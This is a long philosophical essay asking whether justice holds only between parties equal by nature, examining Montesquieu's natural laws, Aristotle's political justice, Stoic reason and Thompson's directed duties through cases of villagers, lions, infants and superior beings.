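# Does justice require the parties to be equal by nature?

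## What the question asks

Philosophers have long disagreed about who can treat whom justly or unjustly. An old answer is that the two must share a nature, which means having the same basic constitution and living under the same natural laws. Beings too unlike each other could still be kind or cruel to each other, but not just or unjust. Other answers make justice depend on comparable power, the benefits of agreement, reason, or what one party could justify to another. All these answers mostly agree when the parties are much alike and about equally strong, but they differ when one side is far stronger.

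Suppose that newcomers camp across the river from a farming village, carrying weapons the villagers can't resist. They want no trade or help, they will be gone in a week, and nobody else will ever hear what they did. They could take the village's winter grain at no risk to themselves. The newcomers all agree that this would be a bad thing to do, but they disagree about what kind of bad thing it would be. One thinks it would be unkind, like refusing a beggar a coin when you have plenty. Another thinks it would be unjust, because the grain belongs to the villagers and taking it would give them a real complaint, even with nobody to hear it.

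Such meetings have happened. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, wrote that their great superiority had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves as far above the peoples he called Indians as humans are above animals. He wrote that they had then thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Hume treated justice and humanity as two restraints, and the newcomers disagree about which of them protects the barns.

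### Justice, beneficence and moral status

Justice here means what one party owes to another who may claim it. In a wider sense, an unjust act is simply a wrong one, and Aristotle distinguished this "universal" justice from a narrower "particular" justice. The newcomers' quarrel makes sense only if justice is meant narrowly, since they agree that the act would be wrong. The core definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due", comes from the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law. A person can demand what is due to him, whereas he can only ask for charity.

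Beneficence, or doing good to others, can be a duty, as justice is. John Stuart Mill distinguished the two in terms of rights in *On the Connexion Between Justice and Utility*, the fifth chapter of his *Utilitarianism*. The duty of charity lets the giver choose whom to help and when, so no particular beggar has a right to the giver's money. An injustice always wrongs an identifiable person who had a right to better treatment.

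Many writers add that others may enforce a duty of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as characteristic of justice but not part of its definition, because a parent ought to divide gifts fairly among the children, yet nobody may rightfully force the parent to do so. Mill went further in one respect, since he thought that people may in principle exact any duty, as they exact a debt. "May" here refers to having the right to enforce a duty, not the power. In the village case, the villagers cannot stop the newcomers, but whether a stronger third party would be within its rights to stop them is a separate question, which has an answer even if no such party exists.

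In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970) imagined Nowheresville, a place with as much benevolence, compassion and pity as possible but no rights. Class notes on the paper from Pomona College point out that its people have duties and can punish or shame those who break them. But they lack the idea that anything is due to another person. Newcomers from Nowheresville might well leave the grain alone, and might punish one of their own who took it, but they would not recognize a villager's claim that he, in particular, had a right to it.

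Moral status is a broader notion than either. A being has moral status if it matters, for that being's own sake, how others treat it. The political philosopher John Rawls held that humans have duties of compassion and humanity toward animals, but that animals lie outside the theory of justice. So the newcomer who calls the theft "only unkind" may think that the villagers count a good deal but have no claims.

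A claim of justice also need not be a claim to an equal share. Some principles of justice are comparative: they fix what one person should get by looking at what others get. Others, such as a right against cruel treatment, are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if animals have claims of justice at all, these are non-comparative claims to food, shelter and freedom from cruelty, and that giving treats to one cat and none to another would hardly be an injustice. The villagers could likewise have a right to keep their barns but no right to a share of the newcomers' wealth. Anyone who holds that justice does not apply to the villagers at all has to deny them even the right to their barns.

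### Directed duties

A directed duty is a duty owed to a particular party, so that breaking it wrongs that party. In *In Defense of Directed Duties*, Julian Jonker (2017) gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. A man who promises to help and then stays in bed has done wrong, and he has also wronged Stephanie. Her brother, who had to carry the piano alone, may be angrier than she is. But Stephanie is the one who could have released the man from his promise beforehand, and he should apologise to her for breaking it.

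Such duties can exist without a promise. In an example from de Kenessey (2019), someone who stamps on another person's carefully built sand castle wrongs its builder. A bystander with a life preserver has a duty to the drowning swimmer to throw it.

It also seems possible to do wrong without wronging anybody. Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, gives the example of lying to a man who is prying into something that is none of his business. The liar may be ashamed, but the prying man has no grievance. Thompson finds a similar contrast in the courts. In a private lawsuit, one person complains of what another did to her, whereas a criminal verdict of "guilty" is about the offender alone. The verdict would have the same form if the offender had harmed a rare bird or an old building instead of a person.

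"X owes it to Y to do A" and "Y has a right against X that X do A" describe the same relation from opposite sides, much as "greater than" and "less than" do. Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, described a right as a claim to something and against someone. If the villagers have a right here, it is a claim against the newcomers that they leave the barns alone.

Who a duty is owed to affects what can outweigh it. Thompson imagines a woman, Sylvia, whose organs would save five patients. According to common sense, it is wrong to kill her to save them, and still wrong if the aim is to stop a tyrant from murdering several other people. What we owe to Sylvia limits how we may pursue any aim, however good.

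Suppose the newcomers want the grain for a town downstream that is hungrier than the village and has more children. If kindness alone protects the village, kindness on a larger scale would seem to favour taking the grain. If the villagers have a claim to the grain, the newcomers need more than a better use for it. A claim to grain is presumably weaker than a claim to life, and Mill allowed that a stronger obligation of justice may override a weaker one. Perhaps the starving town has such a claim, but then the dispute is over whose claim is stronger, and the villagers are a party to it.

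### Three kinds of equality

Two parties are equal by nature when they have the same kinds of needs, faculties and vulnerabilities. They are equal in power when neither can dominate the other without serious loss to itself. They are equal in standing when their claims count as equal in rank, whatever their differences in nature or power.

If the newcomers are human, they are equal to the villagers by nature but not in power. The old claim makes justice depend on a shared nature, so it gives the newcomers no excuse. To put the villagers outside justice, they would need a theory that makes justice depend on power. If the newcomers are instead Martians, who run on sunlight and want the grain for building material, the two groups are unequal in both nature and power. If the village also has weapons as good as the Martians', the groups are equal in power but still unequal by nature. Someone whose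 verdict about the grain changes between versions can see which inequality it depended on.

Standing is harder to identify because it usually accompanies power. Thompson separates the two with a simplified Roman Empire, in which slaves have no place in any legal relation but people of every rank play an ancestor of chess. A master and his slave share a nature but are very unequal in power. The slave can't bring a complaint against his master in court, but he can in the game, because the rules bind both players and a master who makes an illegal move has cheated him.

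Thompson also lets certain corporations into the empire's courts, which provides an opposite case. A trading company has no body and does not get hungry, and it may be much richer than the dock worker who sues it, but the court can still treat their claims as equal in rank.

The question is whether standing depends on nature. Courts and games confer standing by rule, but the dispute about the grain is over whether the villagers have any standing where no common rule confers it. An anatomist could find out whether two parties share a nature, and a war could show whether they are equal in power, but neither would establish whether they have standing. A party could also have some standing but less than another. One of the newcomers might grant that the villagers have genuine claims but rank them below his own.

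### Four questions that run together

People arguing about the grain may disagree about any of four things: whether the stronger party can wrong the weaker, whether the weaker can wrong the stronger, what grounds a claim if there is one, and what would motivate the stronger party to honour it.

A being that can be wronged is not necessarily able to wrong others. Thompson calls those joined by an order of justice potential "mutual wrongers", and he is ready to say the same about Sylvia's duty to you as about yours to her. Yet he also counts the dullest infant among those whom others can wrong, and an infant cannot wrong anybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers influenced by Rawls propose that justice is due only to beings who have, at least in principle, the capacity to act justly themselves. That would exclude animals, and it is a substantive thesis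 about justice that does not follow from the idea of a directed duty.

The duties of the weaker party get less attention. Suppose a villager takes payment to guide the newcomers through a marsh, then slips away at dusk. They lose only an afternoon, and they are strong enough to destroy his house. He still seems to have cheated them, since their strength does not obviously make it acceptable to do so. This judgement seems less secure if the employer is a superior being, one that greatly exceeds humans in power and intellect, such as an angel or a god, because it is hard to say what a human could take from it. The old claim implies that duties of justice lapse in both directions, so beings of different natures can neither cheat nor rob each other.

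The ground of a claim is whatever makes it true that someone has it, while the motive to honour it is whatever would lead the other party to do so. A lender who has lost the paperwork, and whose borrower is about to emigrate, may have no way of getting his money, but the borrower still owes it. Conversely, the newcomers might spare the barns out of pity or a superstition about grain, which would not settle whether the villagers had a claim.

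In Thompson's example of motive and ground coinciding, a driver turns left because turning right might kill Sylvia. Another driver might make the same turn for fear of a manslaughter charge. Sylvia has the same claim on both drivers, but only the first is responding to it. Mill drew a similar distinction between the origin of the feeling of justice and its binding force. He thought the feeling might come from nature and still need correction by a "higher reason".

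Ground and motive may still have the same explanation. On some theories, a rule is a rule of justice because each party gains by keeping it, so a party with nothing to gain has neither a motive nor a duty to keep it. But such a theory needs an argument, since the fact that the newcomers have nothing to fear does not by itself establish it.

### The main answers

Some hold the old view that only beings who share a nature and live under the same natural laws can treat each other justly or unjustly. On this view, human justice does not extend to lions, the elements or superior beings. Others limit justice to a kind or a community, so that claims of justice hold among humans because they share a form of life, or among people who share a practice.

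Hume thought that justice depends on the parties having comparable power, and that humans would owe only gentle treatment to rational creatures too weak ever to resist them. Philosophers count rough equality of power and moderate scarcity among the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which rules of justice are supposed to be possible and needed. Mutual advantage theorists hold that the rules of justice are those each party gains by accepting, given what each could do without an agreement.

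Kant and others who base claims on reason hold that every rational being has claims on every other, whatever its body or strength. Contractualists hold that right conduct follows principles that one could justify to each person affected, however little bargaining power that person has. Defenders of subject-centred justice base a being's claims on its own features rather than on its ability to contribute or retaliate. Some who accept claims between very unequal beings suspect that these claims are not equal in rank, and that a being far above humans would have the stronger ones.

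## The argument from common natural laws: lions, elements and superior beings

The old claim that only beings who share a nature can treat each other justly or unjustly rests on a short argument. The version below is a reconstruction that combines ideas held by several writers, though perhaps none of them accepted all of it.

1. Justice and injustice are relations: one party is just or unjust to another.
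2. Such a relation can hold only under a law common to both parties.
3. Beings of different natures live under different natural laws.
4. So beings of different natures have no law in common.
5. So only beings equal by nature can treat each other justly or unjustly.

According to the conclusion, justice requires the parties to be equal by nature, but that equality may not be enough. Two lions are equal by nature, but nobody thinks that one robs the other by taking a carcass from it.

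Three cases that could arise in the village by the river test the argument. A lion carries off a shepherd's son. The river floods and ruins the winter grain. A superior being empties the barns, although it has no use for grain. If the argument is right, none of these is an injustice to the villagers. Nor would the villagers do an injustice to the lion by tormenting it in a trap, to the river by fouling it, or to the superior being by cheating it. Hardly anyone would dispute the conclusions about the river, and few would accuse the lion of injustice. It is more controversial whether people can wrong the lion, and whether people and the superior being can wrong each other.

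### Justice as a relation

The first premise is easy to accept. In *Droit Naturel*, the eighteenth-century French economist François Quesnay wrote that a man alone on a desert island has a natural right to whatever the island produces. Quesnay thought this right involves nothing just or unjust, because justice and injustice are "relative attributes" and the man has nobody to exercise them on. In the same way, Quesnay wrote, eyes count for nothing where light can't reach.

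The comparison also shows that the premise doesn't require the parties to be equal. Eyes need light, though light is a very different kind of thing from eyes. Similarly, a relation needs two parties, but they can be very unlike each other and have different roles in it, as a debtor and a creditor do. The claim that justice holds only between equals therefore needs another basis, which in this argument is supposed to be the need for a common law.

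### Each kind of being and its laws

The idea that different beings live under different laws is probably best known from the first chapter of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), by the French jurist Montesquieu. He defined laws broadly, as the necessary relations that arise from the nature of things. On this definition everything has laws, and God, the material world, the intelligences superior to man, the beasts, and man each have their own.

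Jean-Patrice Courtois points out in *Loi et action de la loi dans L’Esprit des lois* that these beings do not all follow their laws in the same way. God acts by rules that he made. Matter follows constant rules, without which the world would fall apart. Human beings often break their laws, because they have limited minds and act for themselves. Animals come somewhere in between. In *De l’Esprit des Loix*, Montesquieu wrote that beasts have natural laws because feeling unites them, but no positive laws, which a society makes for itself, because knowledge does not unite them. He added that they sometimes stray even from their natural laws, and that plants follow theirs better.

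All this supports the third premise, that different beings live under different natural laws, but not the next step, that they have no law in common. A Dutch and a Turkish lorry driver live under different national laws, but a single treaty may limit the driving hours of both. According to Montesquieu, human beings also live under several sets of laws at once. As physical beings they obey the same invariable laws as other bodies, as creatures with senses they have passions, and as intelligent beings they have laws that they can understand and break. They could share one of these sets of laws with a being unlike them in every other way.

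Céline Spector (2005), in *Quelle justice ?*, explains that for Montesquieu, relations of equity hold between intelligent beings, whether they are equals or one is subordinate to the other. He gave four examples: intelligent beings ought to obey the laws of their society where there is one, they ought to be grateful for benefits they receive, a created being ought to remain dependent on its creator, and an intelligent being who harms another deserves to suffer the same harm.

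A creature and its creator are about as unequal as two parties can be, so the chapter that supplies the argument's most famous premise also contradicts its conclusion. The examples seem to cover duties in both directions. The lower being owes dependence to the higher, and a human could be ungrateful to an angel. The rule about harm makes no exception for rank, so an angel who blinded a shepherd would deserve to be blinded, even though no shepherd could do it.

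### An essay that may not be Montesquieu's

Another text, the *Essay Concerning the Natural Laws and the Distinction between Justice and Injustice*, seems from its title to address this subject, but it is evidence of Montesquieu's views only if he wrote it. Catherine Volpilhac-Auger traces the attribution in *Works and writings attributed to Montesquieu*. Xavier Védère, the city archivist of Bordeaux, published the essay from a nineteenth-century copy in the city's archives, including it in a 1955 edition of Montesquieu's complete works. Two specialists, Robert Shackleton and Jean Brèthe de La Gressaye, soon doubted that Montesquieu wrote it. Catherine Larrère strengthened their case in the 2006 edition, which prints the essay in an appendix.

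Volpilhac-Auger also doubts that Montesquieu wrote the essay. She argues that somebody put his name on a late copy for no good reason, and that the essay is mostly commonplaces. Its author constantly refers to God, which doesn't fit the approach of *The Spirit of the Laws*, and defines law as a command, whereas Montesquieu's great originality was to define it as a relation. Shackleton suggested that the Genevan jurist Burlamaqui wrote the essay, but nobody has settled who did.

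A chapter in a recent critical edition of *The Spirit of the Laws*, *Natural Law* (2024), defends the essay's attribution to Montesquieu as probable, while admitting that the most respected modern scholars reject it. The case rests partly on the essay's likeness to Isaac Newton's "Concerning Gravity and the Balance of Fluids", which the chapter presents as close enough for a reader to attribute both to the same author. This likeness is weak evidence by itself, because even a strong resemblance to Newton would not distinguish Montesquieu from other writers with similar ideas or explain why he would have abandoned his own definition of law.

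The two definitions give different answers about superior beings. If a law is a command, two parties have a common law when the same authority commands both of them. An angel and a shepherd might both be under God's command, and then the argument would not rule out their wronging each other. God would be in a different position, since he gives the commands and nobody commands him. The later French philosopher Destutt de Tracy also rejected Montesquieu's definition. Spector quotes his objection that "a law is not a relation", but a rule laid down by an authority that we regard as having the right to do so. On that view too, parties with different natures can have a common law as long as they are under the same authority.

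### Three readings of "the same natural laws"

The phrase "the same natural laws" can mean at least three things. On the physical reading, two beings share natural laws if the same laws of physics apply to both. On the constitutional reading, they must be equal by nature, with the same basic constitution. On the rational reading, both must be able to understand and act on the same principles of conduct.

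The table applies each reading to the three cases. "Yes" means only that the parties have a common law in the relevant sense, so the argument does not rule out an injustice.

| Question | Same physical laws | Same constitution | Same law of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a lion wrong us? | Yes | No | No |
| Can we wrong a lion? | Yes | No | No |
| Can fire or flood wrong us? | Yes | No | No |
| Can we wrong fire or flood? | Yes | No | No |
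| Can a superior being wrong us? | Yes, if it has a body | No | Yes |
| Can we wrong a superior being? | Yes, if it has a body | No | Yes |

On the physical reading, parties share common natural laws if the same physical laws, such as gravity, govern them. Villagers and the river that floods their barn meet this condition, but an angel without a body might not. If this were what justice required, a river could wrong the villagers more easily than an angel could, a result that nobody who holds the old claim wants.

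The deeper problem is that nothing can break a physical law. An unjust act breaks a rule that the agent could have kept, whereas a flooding river does what the laws of physics require. Spector finds an equivocation here in Montesquieu, who used one definition of law for both the physical and the moral world. Gravity acts whether or not anyone understands it or chooses to follow it, but a relation of equity affects what anyone does only if someone does both.

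Montesquieu's second chapter gives some support to the constitutional reading. He described people in a state of nature, before any society or government, and derived their natural laws solely from "the constitution of our being". The laws he listed are peace, food, reproduction and the desire to live in society. These early humans are timid and run from each other. Courtois describes their condition as reciprocity in fear and equality in weakness. A superior being would not share this condition, since it has no reason to fear anyone.

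One can build a reasonable case for the old claim from this. Rules of justice protect people from particular harms. A rule about grain and a rule against killing make sense among beings who can starve and die. An immortal being that never eats would gain nothing from either rule, and it may seem arbitrary to hold it to rules that only address other beings' troubles.

But these natural laws can't settle a question of justice. Spector says they are inclinations people feel, not moral precepts, and she compares Montesquieu's state of nature to an ethical void. If two starving men reach for the same loaf, the natural law of seeking food explains why they both reach, but it doesn't determine whose loaf it is.

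A wrongdoer probably doesn't have to be vulnerable to the kind of harm it does, either. Some people are born unable to feel pain. Such a man could still wrong his neighbour by breaking her fingers, and he could hardly defend himself by saying that it wouldn't have hurt him. Similarly, a being that never eats could rob villagers of their grain. A defender might reply that this man differs from his neighbour in one respect, while a superior being differs from her in nearly all. But each of these differences seems to affect what others could do to the superior being, and none of them makes the villagers less hungry when it takes their grain.

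The argument also depends on how alike two constitutions must be. Like humans, lions need food, feel pain and die. Montesquieu thought that beasts lack our hopes and fears and die without knowing what death is, so he could have excluded lions because of these differences. But if small differences are enough, they can exclude humans as well. Montesquieu attacked defenders of slavery who appealed to differences of custom or appearance. As Spector notes in *Equality*, he mocked them by writing in their voice that the people they enslaved "could not possibly be men". If these people were men, he went on, one might begin to doubt that their masters were Christians.

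For Montesquieu, the natural equality of human beings was a foundation of their duties of justice to each other. This does not establish the old claim that justice requires the parties to be equal by nature. Equality could be enough to give all humans claims on each other without being the only thing that gives anyone a claim, just as a ticket is enough to get someone into a theatre even though the actors get in without one.

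On the rational reading, a lion has no law in common with the shepherd because it can't consider whether he has a right to keep his son. A superior being can consider this, presumably better than the shepherd can. Montesquieu wrote that denying that justice existed before positive laws is like denying that a circle's radii were equal before anyone drew one. If justice is like geometry in this respect, it is the same for superior beings as for us, though they may understand more of it. Kant later argued, on other grounds, that moral law holds for all rational beings.

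Montesquieu attributed ignorance and error to all finite intelligences, which would include angels, so an angel could apparently misjudge what it owes the villagers and wrong them. A perfect God would never wrong them, and neither would the river, but only God would be keeping to a standard. The "yes" in the table means that this standard applies to superior beings, even if some would never fall short of it.

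Montesquieu's comparison with geometry is open to dispute. *Montesquieu, Natural Law, and Natural Right*, in NLNRAC's online collection on natural law, notes that the comparison seems to make natural law a deductive science. Yet in his next two chapters Montesquieu explained society, war and government by what people's passions lead them to do. Hume criticised the first chapter's theory that all right rests on relations, but NLNRAC faults him for never asking whether that chapter is consistent with the next two.

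Even if the comparison with a circle was Montesquieu's considered view, no one can learn what to do from the fact that a circle's radii are equal. An angel might know precisely how much the villagers need their grain and still ask why it should leave the grain alone. The rational reading works only if principles of conduct also bind anyone who can understand them. That is a substantial claim, and the comparison does not prove it.

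### Whether the argument works on any one reading

An argument can look sound because a word changes its meaning between premises. For example, two singers can perform a duet only in the same key, but it doesn't follow that two people with different front-door keys can't sing together. The argument from common natural laws avoids this mistake only if "natural laws" means the same thing in every premise.

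The premise that beings of different natures live under different laws is false if "laws" means physical laws. Lions, rivers and villagers differ in nature, but the same physics applies to them all.

On the constitutional reading, that premise is true by definition, because differing in nature means having a different constitution. But the premise that justice needs a common law then means that justice can hold only between beings with the same kinds of needs, powers and vulnerabilities, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The argument is valid, but it gives someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it.

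The need for a common law is most plausible on the rational reading, since it would be strange to accuse someone of breaking a rule he could not have understood. But on this reading it is false that beings of different natures must live under different laws, because an angel and a shepherd could understand the same rule. One could make that claim true by redefining "nature" as the possession or lack of reason. The conclusion would then be that justice holds only among rational beings, which excludes the lion and includes the superior being. This view is respectable, but it differs from the original claim.

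The argument therefore seems to owe its appeal to a shift in the meaning of "law". The premise that justice needs a common law sounds right when "law" means a rule that both parties could follow, while the premise that lions and gods live under other laws than ours sounds right when "law" refers to their bodies, appetites and strength. Nothing connects the two premises when they are read in these different senses.

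A defender could argue that a being with a different constitution would have a different law of reason, because reasoning about what to do begins from what one needs. A being without hunger or fear would begin from different needs. It might have no use for property, and it might find promises unnecessary because it can foresee what everyone will do.

This is probably the best repair available, but it is still inadequate. A doctor who will never be pregnant can learn and follow the rules for treating pregnant women. Similarly, a superior being that needs nothing could understand a rule against taking what others need to live. The repair would work only if the being could not understand what hunger means for the villagers, which would be odd given that its intellect is far greater than theirs.

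The limitation is more likely to be on the human side. The villagers may have no idea what counts as an injury to a superior being. Perhaps it minds when people speak its name at night, which they do every evening. We would normally say that their ignorance excuses them, not that the being has no claim. If its interests were so strange that no human could ever learn to respect them, we would have a stronger case for saying that humans owe it nothing with regard to those interests. They might still understand that they had promised it something.

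### From "it cannot wrong us" to "we cannot wrong it"

In the table, the two answers about each being are always the same because sharing a law is mutual. The argument can therefore never imply that one party can wrong the other but can't be wronged by it. It supports the inference that we can't wrong a lion because it can't wrong us, which many people make about animals without much thought.

Infants are a counterexample, because they can be wronged but can't wrong anybody. Suppose a baby inherits a house, and her guardian sells it and gambles away the money. He has wronged her, because the house was hers. If she learns of it at twenty, she can complain on her own behalf about what he did when she was a baby.

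One reply is that the infant has claims because she will later be able to reason. That explains the case of the house quite well, but it works less well if the infant has an illness that will kill her within the year and someone hurts her for amusement. She will never reason, but it is hard to believe that he has done her no wrong.

Another reply is that the wrong is really done to her parents, who love her. But she may be an orphan, and if her parents were the ones who hurt her, this reply implies that they wronged nobody.

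A stronger reply appeals to the kind of being the infant is. Human beings normally grow up to reason, so perhaps a law made for humans covers every human, including those who can't follow it. Aristotle and the Stoics treated justice as a bond within a community, and their work could be used to support such a view. This may well explain why the infant has claims and the lion has none. But the inference still fails, because others can wrong the infant even though she can't wrong anyone. Someone who appeals to her kind has given up the requirement that both parties be able to keep the law, and needs another reason to exclude the lion.

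The constitutional reading accounts for infants a little better than the rational one. An infant has much the same needs and vulnerabilities as an adult, though not yet the same faculties. If justice depends on needs and vulnerabilities, it applies to her from the start. But the lion also has needs and vulnerabilities, many of them like ours, so it becomes harder to explain why a lack of reason should exclude the lion from justice if it doesn't exclude the infant.

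This doesn't prove that lions have claims of justice. Being hurt may not be enough for having a claim, and a claim may require something that infants have and lions lack. But infants have claims even though they don't know any better, so if lions have no such claims, the reason can't be that they don't know any better. Tormenting a trapped lion may be cruel but not unjust, though defending that view requires some other difference between lions and infants.

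The same inference can also go in the opposite direction, from "we cannot wrong it" to "it cannot wrong us", which matters for superior beings. Suppose a god is so far beyond human reach that people cannot wrong it. They can't injure it or take anything it wants, and it has never relied on their word. The villagers would then be roughly like the infant with her guardian, but only in being unable to wrong the god. The guardian could not excuse himself by saying that the infant could never have cheated him, and it is hard to see why the god could use that excuse after emptying the villagers' barns.

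## Justice as a bond within a kind or community

The argument from common natural laws did not establish which laws the parties had to share. Another argument for the same conclusion is that justice applies only among beings who live together, or who at least belong to a kind whose members do.

### What beasts lack

In *Works and Days*, written around 700 BC, the Greek poet Hesiod told his brother Perses, with whom he had quarrelled over an inheritance, that Zeus let fish, beasts and birds eat one another because they have no justice, but gave justice to humankind. Philosophers later quoted these lines to show that people can't treat animals unjustly. But Hesiod only compared how animals treat one another with how people ought to treat one another, and he didn't say what a shepherd may do to a sheep. He was also telling Perses to stop behaving badly, so the gift was presumably an ability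 to live justly, which Perses was not using.

A better argument starts from how much people's claims depend on a shared life. Someone who takes a pile of stones from a hillside to mend his wall may be clearing rubbish or robbing the family that piled them up to mark its grazing, depending on what people there understand by such a pile. Ownership, promises and debts all need a common understanding of this sort, which people acquire by growing up among others who have it. Even the claim not to be beaten, which needs no custom, arguably belongs to a way of life in which people feel pain and depend on each other's restraint. A bond within a kind also covers infants, because they are born into it before they can do anything to earn it.

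### How far a community reaches

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that people who share a voyage or a military campaign call each other friends, and he thought that justice in any partnership extends as far as the partnership does. Justice is therefore a matter of degree for him. Two sailors on the same ship have some of it between them, and two citizens of the same city have more.

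Aristotle called the fullest kind of justice political justice. According to *Book 5*, it holds among free people who share a life that aims at self-sufficiency, live under law, and take an equal part in ruling and being ruled. They must also be equal, either arithmetically, so that each counts the same, or proportionately, so that each counts according to merit. What a master owes his slaves, or a father his young children, only resembles political justice. Aristotle reasoned that a man's possessions and young children are like parts of himself, and that nobody chooses to hurt himself. This is a poor reason, because some fathers do choose to hurt their children, which suggests that the children are not parts of them in the relevant sense.

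In a later chapter of *Book 8*, Aristotle wrote that there is no justice towards a tool, a horse, an ox, or a slave considered simply as a slave, because the user and the thing used have nothing in common. He called a slave a living tool. But he added that a master can be friends with the slave considered as a human being, because there seems to be some justice between any human being and anyone else who can share in law or be a party to an agreement.

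In that last remark, Aristotle requires only that the slave be able to share in law. The master and his slave have made no agreement, and the law gives the slave no share in it, so justice between them does not depend on an existing community. If the ability is enough, it is unclear why the other party should have to be human. Aristotle's sentence doesn't include that requirement, though he was surely not thinking of intelligent beings of other species.

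The ox seems to lack this ability. But Lockwood (2024), in *Non-human animals in the Nicomachean and Eudemian Ethics*, argues that the passage does not exclude animals from justice simply for being animals. Oxen and horses were Aristotle's standard examples of household livestock, so he may have meant only that an owner cannot wrong his own property. A few lines earlier, he compared a good king looking after his subjects to a shepherd looking after his sheep. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he also allowed that people and tame animals can have a slight friendship based on usefulness. Since he thought friendship and justice go together, tame animals would have some small share in justice.

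Lockwood's reading is possible, but Aristotle's silence about any exception for the ox counts against it. He does explain how a slave can be an exception to the exclusion, and that exception depends on being able to share in law.

### Beings who need no community

Aristotle put the gods outside the community because they don't need it. In the *Politics*, he wrote that anyone who can't live in society, or is self-sufficient enough not to need it, must be either a beast or a god. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he found it absurd to imagine gods making contracts or returning deposits. People make contracts because they need what others have and can't be sure of getting it, but a self-sufficient god has no such need.

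This shows that gods would have no occasion to practise justice among themselves, but not that a god who did take a deposit from a shepherd could keep it. Similarly, a very rich man may have no reason to borrow a horse, but if he borrows one he still has to return it. Aristotle may have thought that gods have something to do with justice. In *Book 5*, when discussing natural justice, the part of justice that has the same force everywhere, he remarks that what is just changes among humans but perhaps not among the gods.

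The *Politics* also discusses a man so far above his fellow citizens in virtue and political ability that he is like a god among men. Aristotle says that law concerns only those who are equal in birth and capacity, and that men so far above the rest "are themselves a law" (IntraText Library translation). He says anyone who tried to legislate for them would be ridiculous. They would probably answer as the lions did in a fable by Antisthenes, a follower of Socrates, when the hares demanded equality for all at the council of beasts. Aristotle doesn't repeat the answer, but in the usual version the lions ask the hares where their claws and teeth are. He notes that democracies deal with outstanding men by ostracism, a vote to exile someone.

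Aristotle's complaint in this passage is that the city would do the outstanding man an injustice by treating him as an equal. The man must therefore be someone whom others can wrong, and he can claim a larger share. So the passage does not say that justice lapses between a superior being and everyone else, although it is easy to read that way. This fits what Aristotle said about fathers and kings, whose justice with their children and subjects follows merit and is not the same on both sides. He thought very unequal parties could treat each other justly, as long as they did not treat each other as equals.

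The lions are also a strange comparison for a man of exceptional virtue, since their answer to the hares mentions only their weapons. That explains why the hares can't enforce equality, but not why they have no claim to it. The example also doesn't concern a difference of nature, since the outstanding man is as human as the people who might exile him. A being superior by nature might have more merit, as he does, or only more power, like the lions. Aristotle's argument would support a larger share only for a being with more merit.

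### Reason as the bond

The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, held that gods and humans belong to one community. Cicero set out their reasoning in *On the Laws*. Gods and humans both have reason, and right reason is law, so they share law. Those who share law also share justice and belong to the same city. On this view, gods and humans are fellow citizens even though the gods are immortal and far more powerful.

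The Stoics also described how people come to feel this bond through *oikeiosis*, roughly a sense that something belongs to oneself. *Animals And The Limits Of Justice* explains that every animal begins by caring for itself, and that in humans this care extends to family and group, then more weakly to the whole human race, but never to animals. The essay quotes Cicero's report of the Stoic belief that everything else came into being for the sake of gods and humans.

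That belief would be alarming if a superior being held it about us. The Stoics could answer that we have reason and so belong to the same community as that being, however powerful it is. But this answer works only because they made reason the condition for membership. If members had to share the nature of the most powerful among them, humans would be excluded along with other animals.

The Stoic boundary also makes the exclusion of animals depend on facts about their capacity to reason. In a dialogue by Plutarch, a Greek writer of the first and second centuries AD, one speaker lists signs of animal reason such as purpose, memory, gratitude and care for the young. He says he once watched a ship's dog, while the crew was away, drop stones into a half-empty jar of oil to raise the level. Such stories may be unreliable, but if any were true, a Stoic would have to explain why that much reasoning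 was not enough to bring animals within justice.

### Whether sparing animals would destroy justice

The Stoics had a further argument that the boundary could not be moved. Plutarch gave it to a character named Soclarus, and Porphyry, a philosopher of the third century AD, reported it in a book against eating meat. If we owe justice to animals, then either we go on killing and using them, and act unjustly all the time, or we spare them and cannot live, or can live only as beasts do. Either way, no just human life is possible. We avoid this by accepting Hesiod's boundary. Both versions add that animals can't be just to us and conclude that we can't be unjust to them.

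In Plutarch's dialogue, Autobulus replies that the philosophers are assuming what they ought to prove. They don't let Epicurus assume that a single atom swerves slightly, even to explain free will, so they shouldn't assume that animals lack reason merely because justice would otherwise be difficult. This is a good reply, because the difficulty for justice is not evidence about whether animals have reason.

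Autobulus also denies that the choice is so stark. He credits Pythagoras with a middle course, on which people may kill savage animals that harm them and put gentle ones to work. They can milk goats, shear sheep and keep dogs to guard the flock, and they do wrong only when they destroy animals cruelly or wastefully. He repeats a saying of the philosopher Bion that boys throw stones at frogs for fun, but the frogs die in earnest. Porphyry himself went further and argued that animals have some share of reason and that justice means harming nothing that does no harm.

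*Animals And The Limits Of Justice* rejects the argument on simpler grounds, since people can live without killing animals. It compares the complaint that people would have to live like beasts to slave owners' complaint that they would have to live like slaves if they gave up slavery. Where people really couldn't survive without meat, the argument would show only that they had an excuse for killing. A starving man may have an excellent excuse for stealing bread, but that doesn't mean bakers have no rights. Plutarch reports that Empedocles and Heraclitus accepted the possibility that people can't entirely avoid injustice to animals.

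The remaining argument is that animals can't be just to us. The essay grants that someone who could treat you justly but refuses may lose some of his claims on you. But an animal that has no idea of justice hasn't refused to be just, and the infant in her guardian's care shows that others can wrong a being that can't wrong them. Defending the boundary by its usefulness therefore fails. A better defence would explain why sharing a life or a faculty creates claims at all.

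### One law, or two laws alike

Thompson calls any system under which people can wrong each other, such as chess or Athenian law, an order of right. A just person may think she owes it to Sylvia not to kill her, even if no court or game has a rule about it. Thompson asks what order of right she could be relying on and who else belongs to it, and he concludes that every candidate account has a serious fault.

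Thompson's main premise is that an order of right can't exist without the knowledge of those it joins. A law that nobody could learn would bind nobody, whereas a lake exists whether or not anyone has heard of it. Thompson mentions a Greek tyrant who put his laws on top of a high pillar, where nobody could read them. With directed duties, the requirement applies to both parties. One must normally be able to think "I owe her this" and the other "he owes me this", and they must have the same order in mind. Infants and some adults may never manage it, but across the group as a whole this agreement can't be an accident.

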